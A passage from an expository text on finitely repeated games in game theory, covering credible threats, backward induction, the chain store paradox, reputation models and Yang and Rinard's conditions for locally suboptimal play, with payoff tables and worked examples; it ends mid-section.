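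Players can cooperate in the first of three rounds if x, the payoff each gets when both choose the third action, is at least 1/2. They choose the third action in the last two rounds if both cooperated in the first, and otherwise defect in both, which gives them 0. A player who defects in the first round gains 1 immediately but loses 2x later, so there is no net gain from defecting when 2x is at least 1. At x = 1/2, each player gets 3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 4, compared with 1.5 from playing the better stage equilibrium in all three rounds. If x were 0.1, they would need ten closing rounds instead of two.

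The same action can also serve as both the temptation and the punishment. Ray (2006), in lecture notes also called *Repeated Games*, gives a two-round example in which action E does both. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, and a player who chooses E against a cooperator gets 6. Both choosing E is a stage equilibrium that gives each player 1, and another stage equilibrium gives each player 4. A player who takes the extra 1 in the first round therefore gets 1 instead of 4 in the second. This loss of 3 is enough to sustain cooperation in the first round at any discount factor of 1/3 or more.

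### Why cooperation stops before the end

In the first table's game, two players who have cooperated in the first nine rounds both defect in the tenth. The plan calls for D in that round, so neither is retaliating or breaking an understanding. If the plan called for C, each player could gain 1 by defecting and would have no later round in which to lose anything.

When the gain from defecting is larger, cooperation has to stop sooner. In the version where a lone defector gets 7, defecting in the next-to-last round gains 3. Punishment in the last round can lower the defector's payoff by only 3 − 1 = 2, or by 2.25 if the punishment is the mixed equilibrium, so the players can't cooperate in either of the last two rounds.

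Both players know from the start that cooperation will end, and in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma this is enough to stop them from ever cooperating. As Slantchev puts it, that game "unravels from its endpoint". Its players know exactly what will happen in round T, so nothing they do in round T − 1 can affect it. When P is available, they know only that they won't cooperate in round T. Their behaviour in round T − 1 determines whether they then play (D, D) or (P, P).

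Because of the closing phase, each player gets k(c − H) less than they would by cooperating in all T rounds. This loss is 1 in the first table's game. It is the same however long the game is, so it hardly affects the average payoff per round in a long one.

### A punishment that nobody sees

If both players follow the plan, they choose C in every round except the last, when they choose D. They never choose P. But if P were removed from the game, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium would be for both to defect in every round, giving each player a total of 3T, which is T − 1 less than under the plan.

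In a single round, P would not help the players, because it only adds two stage equilibria that are worse than (D, D). In the repeated game, P helps because the players can use these worse equilibria as threats.

This makes the threat hard to detect from behaviour. Someone who watched the ten rounds would see nine of cooperation and one of defection, and might attribute the cooperation to trust or habit. To detect the threat, they would have to learn how each player would have responded to an earlier defection, which never occurred.

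Players who comply also pay nothing for the severity of the punishment. If (P, P) paid 0.5 instead of 1, they would still get 4T − 1. There is a limit, though. If (P, P) paid less than 0, a player facing P would rather choose C or D and get 0, so (P, P) would no longer be a stage equilibrium and the threat would stop being credible. (Whether two players would really sit through (P, P) when both would prefer (D, D) is a separate question.)

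### The same threat can serve one player

The threat of (P, P) can also support outcomes that aren't cooperative. Suppose the players repeat the first table's game three times, and they plan for the row player to choose C in round 1 while the column player chooses D. If she complies, they then play (D, D) twice, and if she doesn't, they play (P, P) twice. She gets 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 by complying and 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 by defecting, so she complies. The column player is already playing his best response in round 1, so he has no reason to deviate.

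He gets 11, the same as under the cooperative plan. She gets 6, compared with 11 under the cooperative plan and 9 if they had both defected three times. All three plans are subgame-perfect equilibria, and so is choosing (P, P) in every round, which gives them 3 each.

Ray makes a similar point about firms that keep prices high in an infinitely repeated game. Many prices can be equilibria, including some above the level that would maximise the firms' joint profit. He warns against assuming that the firms will settle on the one that is best for them. The choice among equilibria has to depend on something other than the definition of equilibrium, such as what the players have agreed or are used to.

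## Why do threats fail when each player has only one equilibrium payoff?

Every credible plan in the last two sections relies on a choice between stage equilibria that give at least one player different payoffs. If each player gets the same payoff in all of them, the players have no way to reward or punish anyone in the last round. Threats then fail in earlier rounds too. If every player has a single stage-equilibrium payoff, then in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of G(T), whatever T is, the players choose a stage equilibrium in every round and after every history.

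### The proof

Let v be a player's only stage-equilibrium payoff, which can differ between players. The proof works backwards from the end of the game.

With one round left, the players must choose a stage equilibrium after every history, so each player gets v.

Now suppose the claim holds whenever n rounds remain. Whatever the players do in the round before those, they will then play a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the n-round game, and each will get nv. Adding these later payoffs to the cells of the stage game, as in the two-round example, raises each player's payoff by the same amount in every cell, so best responses are the same as in a single round. The players therefore choose a stage equilibrium in that round, and each gets v + nv = (n + 1)v from that round on. The same step applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

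Smith's (1995) *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* gives a short induction of this kind for payoffs that covers any finite number of rounds and any positive discount factor up to 1. Discounting replaces nv with v(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ), which is still the same in every cell.

Under the earlier condition, g ≤ k(H − L), a long enough closing phase could outweigh any gain from deviating. Here H and L are equal, so k(H − L) is zero however long the closing phase is.

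### Several equilibria can share one payoff

The condition concerns payoffs, not the number of equilibria. Suppose that players in a prisoner's dilemma have two ways to defect, and it makes no difference which they use:

| | C | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| D1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| D2 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

This game has four pure stage equilibria and infinitely many mixed ones, all worth 3 to each player. The players can agree to choose D1 in round 2 if both cooperated in round 1, and D2 otherwise. Their play in round 2 then depends on round 1, but each gets 3 in round 2 either way, so both defect in round 1 as well.

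A player's equilibrium payoffs include those from mixed equilibria. If a mismatch between D1 and D2 paid 0 instead of 3, the two remaining pure equilibria would each pay both players 3. But each player tossing a coin to choose between D1 and D2 would also be an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 1.5, and the players could use it as a threat.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played twice

Without the third action, the last section's game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Both players defect in round 2 after all four histories, which adds 3 to every payoff in round 1:

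| | Cooperate (C) | Defect (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 4 + 3 = 7, 7 | 0 + 3 = 3, 8 |
| Defect (D) | 8, 3 | 3 + 3 = 6, 6 |

Defecting in the first round still earns a player more in total than cooperating, 8 instead of 7 if the other player cooperates and 6 instead of 3 if the other player defects. Both players therefore defect twice and get 6 each, although they would have had 8 each by cooperating twice. With the original third action, they could each get 3 in the second round after mutual cooperation and only 1 after a defection.

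A thousand rounds change nothing except the size of the waste. Each player gets 3,000 instead of 4,000.

### The chain store

Many people find this conclusion hard to accept, including the man who made it famous. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, which a journal published in 1978, describes a chain store that faces a series of potential competitors. As Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, sets out the game, the store has branches in 20 towns, with one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the store either accepts it peacefully or fights a price war:

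| In each town | Store gets | Competitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, store accepts | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

This is essentially the entry game from the first section, with a new challenger each time. In town 20 the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will accept entry, and the competitor enters. Nothing the store does in town 19 changes that, so it accepts entry there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. All 20 competitors enter, and the store earns 20 × 2 = 40.

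In the model, the store can't deter later competitors by fighting early entrants instead, because each competitor knows that fighting the next entrant won't pay, however many the store has fought before. The store could gain if deterrence worked. Trockel supposes that it fights seven entrants, earning nothing from them, and that the next nine competitors then stay out. By that point it has made 45, already more than 40, with four towns still to come.

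Selten accepted the induction as valid but doubted it as practical advice. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote him as writing that he would follow the deterrence strategy himself if he had to play the store. He had the impression that mathematically trained people see that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". He concluded that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality. He therefore doubted that real players satisfy the proof's premises, which include every competitor's confidence that the store will reason correctly in all the later towns, even after it has fought in several earlier ones.

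The induction also depends on the order of moves. If the store had to choose its response without knowing whether the competitor had entered, "stay out, fight" would be a second equilibrium in each town, because planning to fight doesn't lower the store's payoff if the competitor stays out. Trockel uses this version to build equilibria in which the store deters entry, and argues that it represents the same decision problem as Selten's game. That is debatable, because in Selten's story the store chooses after entry, when fighting lowers its payoff by 2. Making the store choose before it knows about entry comes close to letting it commit to fighting, which it can't do in Selten's game.

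### What credibility costs

In the last section, the threat of (P, P) worked because it was a second stage equilibrium, worth 1 to each player. Now lower that one cell to −1:

| | Cooperate (C) | Defect (D) | Punish (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Defect (D) | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Punish (P) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

A player now earns more from D than from P against every action: 5 instead of 0 against C, 3 instead of 0 against D, and 0 instead of −1 against P. Neither player will choose P in a stage equilibrium, and without P the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so the only stage equilibrium is (D, D). By the theorem, both players defect in every round of every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

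Players who don't insist on credibility can do better. Suppose they play twice and plan to choose C in round 1, then D if both chose C and P otherwise. A player who follows the plan gets 4 + 3 = 7. A player who defects in round 1 gets 5, then at most 0 against P in round 2, for a total of at most 5. Neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium.

Like the plan in Modica's game, this plan is not subgame perfect, because after a defection each player would rather switch from P to C or D and get 0 instead of −1.

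The last section's ten-round plan would still give each player 39, but the threat behind it is no longer credible, and players who believe only credible threats get 30. Making the punishment harsher therefore lowers each player's payoff by 9.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma doesn't allow even an empty threat

If threats need not be credible, how much players can achieve depends on each player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the game above it is 0, because the best response to P yields 0 and no other action by the opponent holds the player to less.

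*Nash equilibria of finitely repeated games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1987) gives the main result on this question. If the stage game has an equilibrium that pays every player more than their minmax payoff, then Nash equilibria of a long enough game can come close to any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least their minmax. (Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by some mixture of the cells.) *Finitely repeated games* (González-Díaz, 2006) later characterised the payoffs that Nash equilibria can approximate in finitely repeated games generally.

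For cooperation, the construction is last section's trigger strategy, except that after a deviation the others hold the deviator to the minmax payoff, m, until the end. With k closing rounds, the plan is a Nash equilibrium if

g ≤ k(H − m),

where H is the deviator's payoff in the stage equilibrium. This is the old condition with m in place of L. In the game above, g is 1 and H − m is 3, so one closing round is enough. Nobody has to check whether the punishers would go through with it.

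In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the harshest thing a player can do is defect. The other player can defect too and get 3, so the minmax payoff is 3. The only stage equilibrium also pays 3, so H − m is zero, and the players can't threaten each other even with punishments they would never carry out.

Both players therefore defect in every round on the path of every Nash equilibrium, not just the subgame-perfect ones. In the last round, anyone who was due to cooperate would defect instead, so both players expect 3 from that round. A player who was due to cooperate in the round before could defect instead, gain at least 1, and then defect again to secure the same 3. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

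Nash equilibrium still permits some odd promises about situations that never arise in play. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, gives an example in which one player always defects. The other also defects, but plans to cooperate for ever if the first player has cooperated ten times. That plan is a best response because the first player never cooperates. Subgame perfection rules the plan out, although both players always defect with or without it.

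### Putting a threat back at the end

Economists have proposed many ways to avoid this collapse. In their later synthesis, Benoît and Krishna argue that all the known ways work by creating or enlarging a threat at the end of the game.

A simple example leaves the prisoner's dilemma unchanged. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player loses 3. Before the first round, the two players put money into a joint account that will be worth 8 at the end. Each then names a division of the 8, and they receive the money only if they name the same one. An even split gives each player 4. If one player has defected, both can instead name the division that gives everything to the other. The defector can't gain by naming a different division, because then neither player receives anything. Since a defector gains 3 but loses 4, the players can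 cooperate in every round. If the game is long and the account earns interest, the initial deposits are tiny.

Benoît and Krishna suggest that a gold watch at retirement might have a similar effect on employees. A guilty conscience might too, if defecting after a long spell of cooperation feels as bad as losing 3 units of payoff.

### Players who settle for nearly the best

Another way to avoid this result comes from the economist Roy Radner, who proposed in 1980 that players might be content with a payoff close to the best available. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 0, 5 and 3, the shortfall they accept can be very small.

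Suppose the players plan to cooperate in the first 91 of 100 rounds and defect in the last nine, and to defect for the rest of the game if anyone defects early. The plan is weakest in round 91, when a player can gain 1 by defecting and lose nothing afterwards. That gain averages 0.1 per round over rounds 91 to 100. Players who ignore gains that small will stick to the plan.

Round 91 is also the only round in which the players must tolerate a payoff below the best they could get. Since they are willing either to cooperate or to defect there, the round works like a stage game with two equilibria, with payoffs of 4 and 3. A player who defects in round 90 gains 1 and then loses 1 in round 91. A player who defects earlier loses more than they gain.

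Benoît and Krishna point out a weakness in measuring the tolerance this way. A player who ignores 0.1 per round over 100 rounds may give up 10 in total, which is a lot to overlook. If players instead ignore gains of up to 1 in total, they can cooperate in all 100 rounds, but in the last round they accept 4 when they could get 5, which is a large sacrifice relative to what is left. Benoît and Krishna therefore prove a version of the result that limits both the total and the average per remaining round. The 91-round plan meets both limits, since nobody can gain more than 1 in total or 0.1 per remaining round by deviating. Even so, someone has to knowingly accept a lower payoff, and the only reason the theory gives is that the loss is small.

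### Doubts about the other player

Players who maximize their own payoff can still cooperate if they are unsure what kind of opponent they face. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues set out to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for a while. In their main model, the column player thinks there is a small probability, q, that the row player can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous action. The row player is actually an ordinary player who wants the highest total payoff.

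We can see why she might cooperate by measuring payoffs relative to mutual defection, which means subtracting 3 from each. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1, a lone defector gets 2, and the other player gets −3. Let q be 0.1.

If she defects without provocation, she reveals that she is not a tit-for-tat player. Both players then know that they are in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so by backward induction each gets 0 in every later round. Defecting can therefore earn her at most 2 in total from that round on.

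If she imitates tit-for-tat, he still has a reason to cooperate. With n rounds left, he could cooperate until she defects and then defect for the rest of the game. That would earn him n against a real tit-for-tat player and at least −3 against an ordinary one, so he can expect at least 0.1n − 3. Her total as an imitator can't be more than 5 below his, because she answers every defection of his except perhaps the last. The value of continuing to imitate tit-for-tat therefore grows with the number of rounds left, whereas stopping is never worth more than 2.

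Kreps and colleagues' general bound implies that, with these numbers, she is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 162 rounds remain. This is a worst-case figure, and they note that their bounds are loose. The figure doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds she imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 838.

The threat here is the loss of her reputation, and it is credible because both players would defect once she lost it. Kreps and colleagues show that the effect survives even if he knows she is an ordinary player, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She then tries to deceive him, and he pretends to be deceived because he benefits too.

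However, if the only uncertainty is whether one player enjoys mutual cooperation enough not to defect against a cooperator, both players still defect in every round. If each player has this doubt about the other, cooperation becomes possible, but they may still defect in every round.

A similar doubt can make the chain store's threat credible. Trockel describes models from 1982, by Kreps and Robert Wilson and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which competitors suspect that the store may like to fight or be unable to do anything else. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early entrants, and most competitors stay out until close to the end. Trockel finds this realistic but unsatisfying as an answer to Selten, whose puzzle assumed that everyone knew the store's payoffs.

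Another difficulty is that one can get almost any result by choosing the right doubt about a player's rationality. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that varying the type of irrational player, while keeping its probability as small as they like, can produce the whole range of equilibrium payoffs found in infinitely repeated games. They see a possible advantage in this, since one could reject an equilibrium that relied on an implausible kind of irrationality. Benoît and Krishna reply that a single kind of irrational player, one who is indifferent between all outcomes, is enough to produce all these payoffs, and that the doubt need only arise near the end of the game.

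The players may also be unsure when the game will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of T makes cooperation possible.

### Can backward induction cross a very long game?

In *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, Sakahara and Sato (2025) question the induction itself. They start from the observation that people can't tell a pile of a billion dollar bills from a pile with one more. They use an alternative to standard set theory in which two very large numbers can be indistinguishable in this way. Each step between neighbouring numbers is too small to notice, but many steps can add up to a noticeable difference.

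Backward induction relies on a chain of comparisons, one for each round. Sakahara and Sato show that in their framework this chain can break, so that a player may prefer one outcome to another in a single round but prefer a long run of the second to a long run of the first. To guarantee that repeating a stage equilibrium remains subgame perfect, they need to assume that preferences carry over along very long chains, which they call huge transitivity. Without this assumption, new equilibria can appear in games such as the chain store game.

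As in Radner's idea, players overlook small differences. This is most plausible in games so long that nobody keeps count of the rounds. It is of little help with a prisoner's dilemma played twice, or with Selten's original 20 towns, where a competitor can easily count how many are left.

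## Which two-player games allow locally suboptimal play?

As the last section showed, locally suboptimal play requires at least one player to have more than one equilibrium payoff. But in some games that meet this condition, locally suboptimal play never occurs, however many rounds there are.

Yang and Rinard found exactly which two-player games allow it. The one-payoff result was already in many textbooks, but nobody had given a condition that was both necessary and sufficient. Their simplest theorem assumes that players use only pure strategies, so V1 and V2 contain payoffs from pure equilibria only. Locally suboptimal play then occurs in some subgame-perfect equilibrium of G(T), for some T, exactly when the stage game fits one of these descriptions:

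- Both players have more than one equilibrium payoff, and at least one pair of actions is not a stage equilibrium.
- Only the row player has more than one equilibrium payoff, and at some pair of actions the column player is best responding but she is not.
- Only the column player has more than one equilibrium payoff, and at some pair of actions the row player is best responding but he is not.

If both players have several equilibrium payoffs, every game allows locally suboptimal play except those in which a player's own action never affects that player's payoff. If only one player has several, the game also needs a suitable pair of actions, because the last round cannot be used to reward or punish the other player.

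A game with no pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, fits none of the descriptions. The players have no pure stage equilibrium to play in the last round, so the repeated game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies.

### Trying the theorem on four games

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player's only equilibrium payoff is 3, so the theorem rules out locally suboptimal play.

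The original two-round game qualifies. The row player's equilibrium payoffs are 1 and 3, the column player's is always 1, and at (Down, Left) he is best responding while she is not. He is best responding in every cell, so (Up, Right) also works. At (Up, Right), she gets 0 and could get 1 by playing Down. If the players choose (Up, Left) in the second round after she plays Up and (Down, Right) after she plays Down, she gets 0 + 3 = 3 by complying and 1 + 1 = 2 by deviating.

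In Yang and Rinard's next example, each player can give the other 1 at no cost:

| | Keep | Give |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Give | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each player has two equilibrium payoffs, 0 and 1. But a player's own action has no effect on that player's own payoff, so all four cells are stage equilibria and locally suboptimal play is impossible. The players can still make credible threats. For example, the column player can plan to give in round 2 only if the row player gave in round 1. The row player then has a reason to give in round 1, but she sacrifices nothing by doing so, because giving was already a best response.

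Their other example is less obvious:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Middle | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Four of the six cells are stage equilibria: (Top, Left), (Middle, Left), (Middle, Right) and (Bottom, Right). The row player gets 3 in some of them and 2 in others, so the players could use later rounds to threaten her. The column player gets 2 in all of them.

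Suppose the players try to start with (Top, Right). The row player gets 1 when she could get 2, and one later round is enough to make up the difference. But the column player gets 1 from Right and would get 2 from Left, and he will get 2 in each later round whatever he does now. He therefore plays Left, which leads to the stage equilibrium (Top, Left). At (Bottom, Left) he would switch to Right for the same reason. A threat could make the row player accept a lower payoff in a round, but the column player would deviate from both pairs that require her to do so.

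Changing a single number removes the obstacle. If the column player got 2 instead of 1 at (Top, Right), he would be willing to play Right there. The row player could then accept 1 in the first of two rounds, for a total of 1 + 3 = 4, the same as the 2 + 2 she would get by deviating. (If the players can randomise, even the original table allows locally suboptimal play.)

### Building the threats

To prove that every game that fits a description allows locally suboptimal play, Yang and Rinard construct the strategies.

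Suppose first that only the row player has more than one equilibrium payoff. By assumption, there is a pair of actions at which the column player is best responding but the row player could gain some amount g by deviating. The players choose that pair in round 1. They then play k rounds of the row player's best equilibrium, worth H to her, if she complied, or of her worst, worth L, if she deviated.

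As in the earlier examples, she complies if g ≤ k(H − L), and k can be as large as needed. The column player has no reason to deviate in round 1, because he is best responding and his later payoffs are the same either way. From round 2 on, the players follow a sequence of stage equilibria that no later action can change, so the strategies are subgame perfect. The same construction works with the roles exchanged.

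If both players have more than one equilibrium payoff, the chosen pair may require a sacrifice from both. One equilibrium might not reward them both, since her favourite may be the one he likes least. Yang and Rinard therefore divide the later rounds between the players. After round 1 there are 2k rounds, in which the players alternate between two stage equilibria:

| What happened in round 1 | Rounds 2, 4, 6, … | Rounds 3, 5, 7, … |
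|---|---|---|
| Both complied | Row's best equilibrium | Column's best equilibrium |
| Only the row player deviated | Row's worst equilibrium | Column's best equilibrium |
| Only the column player deviated | Row's best equilibrium | Column's worst equilibrium |
| Both deviated | Any stage equilibrium | Any stage equilibrium |

If the row player deviates, her payoff in each of the k rounds set aside for her drops from H1, her highest equilibrium payoff, to L1, her lowest. Her payoffs in the other rounds stay the same, so she loses k(H1 − L1). The column player similarly loses k(H2 − L2) if he deviates. The players choose k large enough that each loss is at least as large as the gain from deviating. What they do after both deviate doesn't affect either comparison, because equilibrium only requires that neither player can gain by deviating alone.

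Alternation of this kind already appeared in a two-player theorem that Benoît and Krishna proved in 1985, which Dall'Ara describes in *Repeated Games with Observable Actions*. In that theorem, the stage game has two equilibria that the players rank in opposite order. The players alternate between the two at the end of the game, and punish a deviator with the one that he or she likes less.

### Threats that sustain waste

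Nothing in the construction requires the first round to be good for anyone. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but she would rather go to a concert and he would rather go to a match. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes:

| | Concert | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Match | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The pure equilibria of the stage game are for both players to go to the concert or for both to go to the match. Each player gets 1 in one equilibrium and 2 in the other, and going to different events is not an equilibrium. So the game allows locally suboptimal play, and an equilibrium of the repeated game can include a round in which the players go to different events.

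In a three-round plan, she goes to the concert and he goes to the match in round 1, and both get 0. Then they go to the concert together, and then to the match together. If one of them deviates in round 1, they spend the other two rounds at the event that the deviator likes less:

| Round 1 (her choice, his choice) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Her total | His total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert, Match | Both Concert | Both Match | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
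| Match, Match | Both Match | Both Match | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Concert, Concert | Both Concert | Both Concert | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Match, Concert | Both Concert | Both Match | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |

If she joins him at the match in round 1, she gains 1 but loses 1 in round 2, because they then don't go to the concert. She ends up with 3 either way, and so does he if he joins her at the concert. Both are indifferent, so neither can gain by deviating and the plan is subgame perfect. Two more rounds, one at each event, would give them a strict reason to comply, because each would then get 6 by complying and 5 by deviating.

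Under the threat, they get exactly 3 each, which is a very bad outcome. If they went to the same event every evening on any fixed timetable, their totals would add up to 9 and neither would get less than 3. Every such timetable is therefore at least as good for both of them and better for at least one.

They can also miss each other in the first ten rounds of a 30-round game and then alternate between the two events for the other 20, with the same punishment for deviating. Each gets 10 × (2 + 1) = 30 by complying. A player who deviates in round 1 also gets 1 + 29 = 30, and one who deviates later in the first ten rounds gets less. If they had alternated from the start, each would have got 45.

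With pure strategies, the players can waste at most a third of the rounds. A player who knows where the other is going can always go there too and get at least 1, so in equilibrium each gets at least T in total. Their combined payoff is therefore at least 2T, and since they earn a combined 3 in each round they spend together, they must spend at least two thirds of the rounds together.

The threats here are also easier to believe than the threat of (P, P) in the three-action game. If she deviates, the punishment is that they both go to his preferred event in every remaining round. He gets 2 per round from this, compared with an average of 1.5 in the closing rounds if she complies. The plan itself is odd, since nobody gains from the wasted evening. The theorem shows only that such a plan can be an equilibrium, not that two people would ever settle on it.

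### Why no other game allows it

Now suppose a game fits none of the three descriptions. If it has no pure equilibrium, the repeated game has no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium. If each player has only one equilibrium payoff, the earlier one-payoff theorem applies. If both players have several equilibrium payoffs, every pair of actions must be a stage equilibrium, so neither player can make a locally suboptimal choice.

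In the only other case, one player has several equilibrium payoffs and the other has one. Say the row player is the one with several. Since the game doesn't fit the description, she must be best responding at every pair of actions where the column player is. Yang and Rinard then work backwards:

1. In the last round, the players choose a stage equilibrium after every history.
2. Suppose that they do so in each of the last n rounds. If the column player's only equilibrium payoff is v, he gets nv over those rounds whatever he does in the round before.
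3. His choice in that earlier round therefore affects only his payoff in that round, so he best responds.
4. Whenever he is best responding, so is she, and the pair is a stage equilibrium.

Steps 2 to 4 then apply to the round before that one, and so on back to round 1. The table with Top, Middle and Bottom shows a game of this kind. The row player would respond to a threat, but the argument does not depend on how she would respond, because the column player's best response is enough to force a stage equilibrium.

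### The player with one equilibrium payoff

This reasoning also determines which player accepts a lower payoff in games that do allow locally suboptimal play. After the last round in which such play occurs under any history, the players choose stage equilibria whatever happened before. A player who gets the same payoff in every stage equilibrium therefore can't change their later payoffs by what they do in that round. That player must be best responding, so the other player must be accepting less.

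In earlier rounds, the player with one equilibrium payoff may accept less too. The following game gives the row player a third action, Help, which is good for the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Help | 2, 4 | 1, 2 |

The only pure equilibria of the stage game are (Up, Left) and (Down, Right). The row player gets 3 in the first and 1 in the second, and the column player gets 1 in both.

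In a two-round game, a threat can make her help in the first round. The players start with (Help, Left). In the second round, they choose (Up, Left) if she helped and (Down, Right) if she didn't. She gets 2 + 3 = 5 by helping and at most 3 + 1 = 4 otherwise. He gets 4 + 1 = 5, compared with 2 if they chose (Up, Left) twice.

So he does have something to lose over two rounds. In a three-round game, the players can start with (Help, Right), where he gets 2 but could get 4 by playing Left. If he plays Right, they follow the two-round plan in which she helps. If he plays Left, they play (Up, Left) twice. He gets 2 + 5 = 7 by complying and 4 + 2 = 6 by deviating, so he complies. She has no reason to deviate in the first round either, because Help is her best response to Right and later play doesn't depend on her move.

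The column player makes this sacrifice in round 1 even though he has only one equilibrium payoff. In round 2, the last round with locally suboptimal play, he best responds, as the argument requires. In the original two-round game he could not make such a sacrifice, because he gets 1 in every cell.

Smith studied chains of this kind in games with any number of players. Threats against some players change how they play, which changes what others stand to lose, and so on. If a chain eventually reaches everyone, Smith says the game has recursively distinct Nash payoffs. In his three-player example, without discounting, player 3's payoff differs between equilibria even when the game is played only once. Player 2's payoff differs only in games of at least five rounds, and player 1's only in games of at least 19.

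Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"*, states the condition more simply as requiring that, for some T, every player has at least two subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs in G(T). Smith used this condition to determine which payoffs long games can approximate. Demeze-Jouatsa found that the strategies in Smith's proof were not always subgame perfect, but gave another proof of the same result.

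Yang and Rinard's condition is weaker in this respect, because it requires only that at least one player accepts a lower payoff in some round, so the chain doesn't have to reach both players.

### How many rounds are enough?

The constructions also give a sufficient number of rounds. If only one player has several equilibrium payoffs, k + 1 rounds are enough, where k is again g / (H − L), rounded up. If both players have several, k is the larger of their two values, and 2k + 1 rounds are enough. Any longer game also works, because stage equilibria can be added at the end on a fixed schedule.

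Yang and Rinard's published version of this bound leaves out the rounding, which matters when both players need rewards. Suppose that each player in the battle of the sexes got 0.5 instead of 0 when she goes to the concert and he goes to the match. Each could then gain 0.5 by deviating, and the unrounded formula would give 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2 rounds. But with a single closing round, only one of them can get 2. The other gets 1 at most, has nothing to lose by deviating, and takes the extra 0.5. They therefore need three rounds, which is what the rounded formula gives.

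The number of rounds needed also depends on which pair of actions the players choose. In the original battle of the sexes, k is 1 if each goes to their own favourite event, so three rounds are enough. If each instead goes to the other's favourite, they still get 0, but either could get 2 by deviating, so k is 2 and the formula gives five rounds.

Even for a given pair, a shorter game may be enough, because the bound comes from one construction. For (C, C) in Yang and Rinard's three-action game, the formula gives three rounds, but two are enough. Both players prefer (D, D) to (P, P), so one final round can reward or punish either of them, and they don't have to take turns.

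In other games, the players need every round that the formula gives. Suppose the players in the battle of the sexes each get −10 instead of 0 when they miss each other. If each goes to their own favourite event, either could gain 11 by deviating, and the formula gives 23 rounds. Complying then yields −10 + 11 × 3 = 23, and deviating yields 1 + 22 = 23.

No shorter game is enough. Over n closing rounds, the two players together earn 3n if they comply, and either player gets at least n after deviating. Their possible losses from deviating therefore add up to at most 3n − 2n = n. Each loss must be at least 11, so n must be at least 22.

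Someone who solved the game for two rounds, then three, then four to settle the question would find only stage equilibria until they reached 23 rounds. We can make that number as large as we like by increasing the players' loss from missing each other. Yang and Rinard point out that this search would never end for a game that never allows locally suboptimal play. With their theorem, we only need to find the pure equilibria in the payoff table, compare each player's payoffs in them, and look for a suitable pair of actions among the remaining cells.

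The theorem assumes that players add up their payoffs without discounting. With discounting, a game can fit one of the descriptions and still not allow locally suboptimal play. In the battle of the sexes with a cost of 10, a player with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 could never lose more than 9 from all later rounds by deviating, even if complying earned 2 in each of them and deviating earned 1. That is less than the 11 gained by deviating now, so players this impatient would never accept the lower payoff.

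## What changes when players can randomise?

With pure strategies, the last section's game with Top, Middle and Bottom never allows locally suboptimal play, however many rounds there are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Middle | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The row player could make a sacrifice only at (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Left), and the column player would deviate from both.

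If she can randomise, she can keep him from deviating by playing Top with probability 1/4 and Bottom with probability 3/4. He then expects 1.75 from Right (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2) and 1.25 from Left, so Right is his best response. She is not best responding, because she plays Top a quarter of the time, which earns her 1 against Right when she could earn 2.

### The other player sees only the action

Making her choose this mixture is harder than making her choose a single action, because the column player sees whether she played Top or Bottom but not the probabilities she used. If she played Bottom every time, he would have nothing to punish. (Some theorems about long games avoid this problem by assuming that players can see each other's probabilities.) She will play Top some of the time only if it earns her exactly as much in total as Bottom does.

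The players can arrange this in a two-round game by treating her better in round 2 if she happened to play Top:

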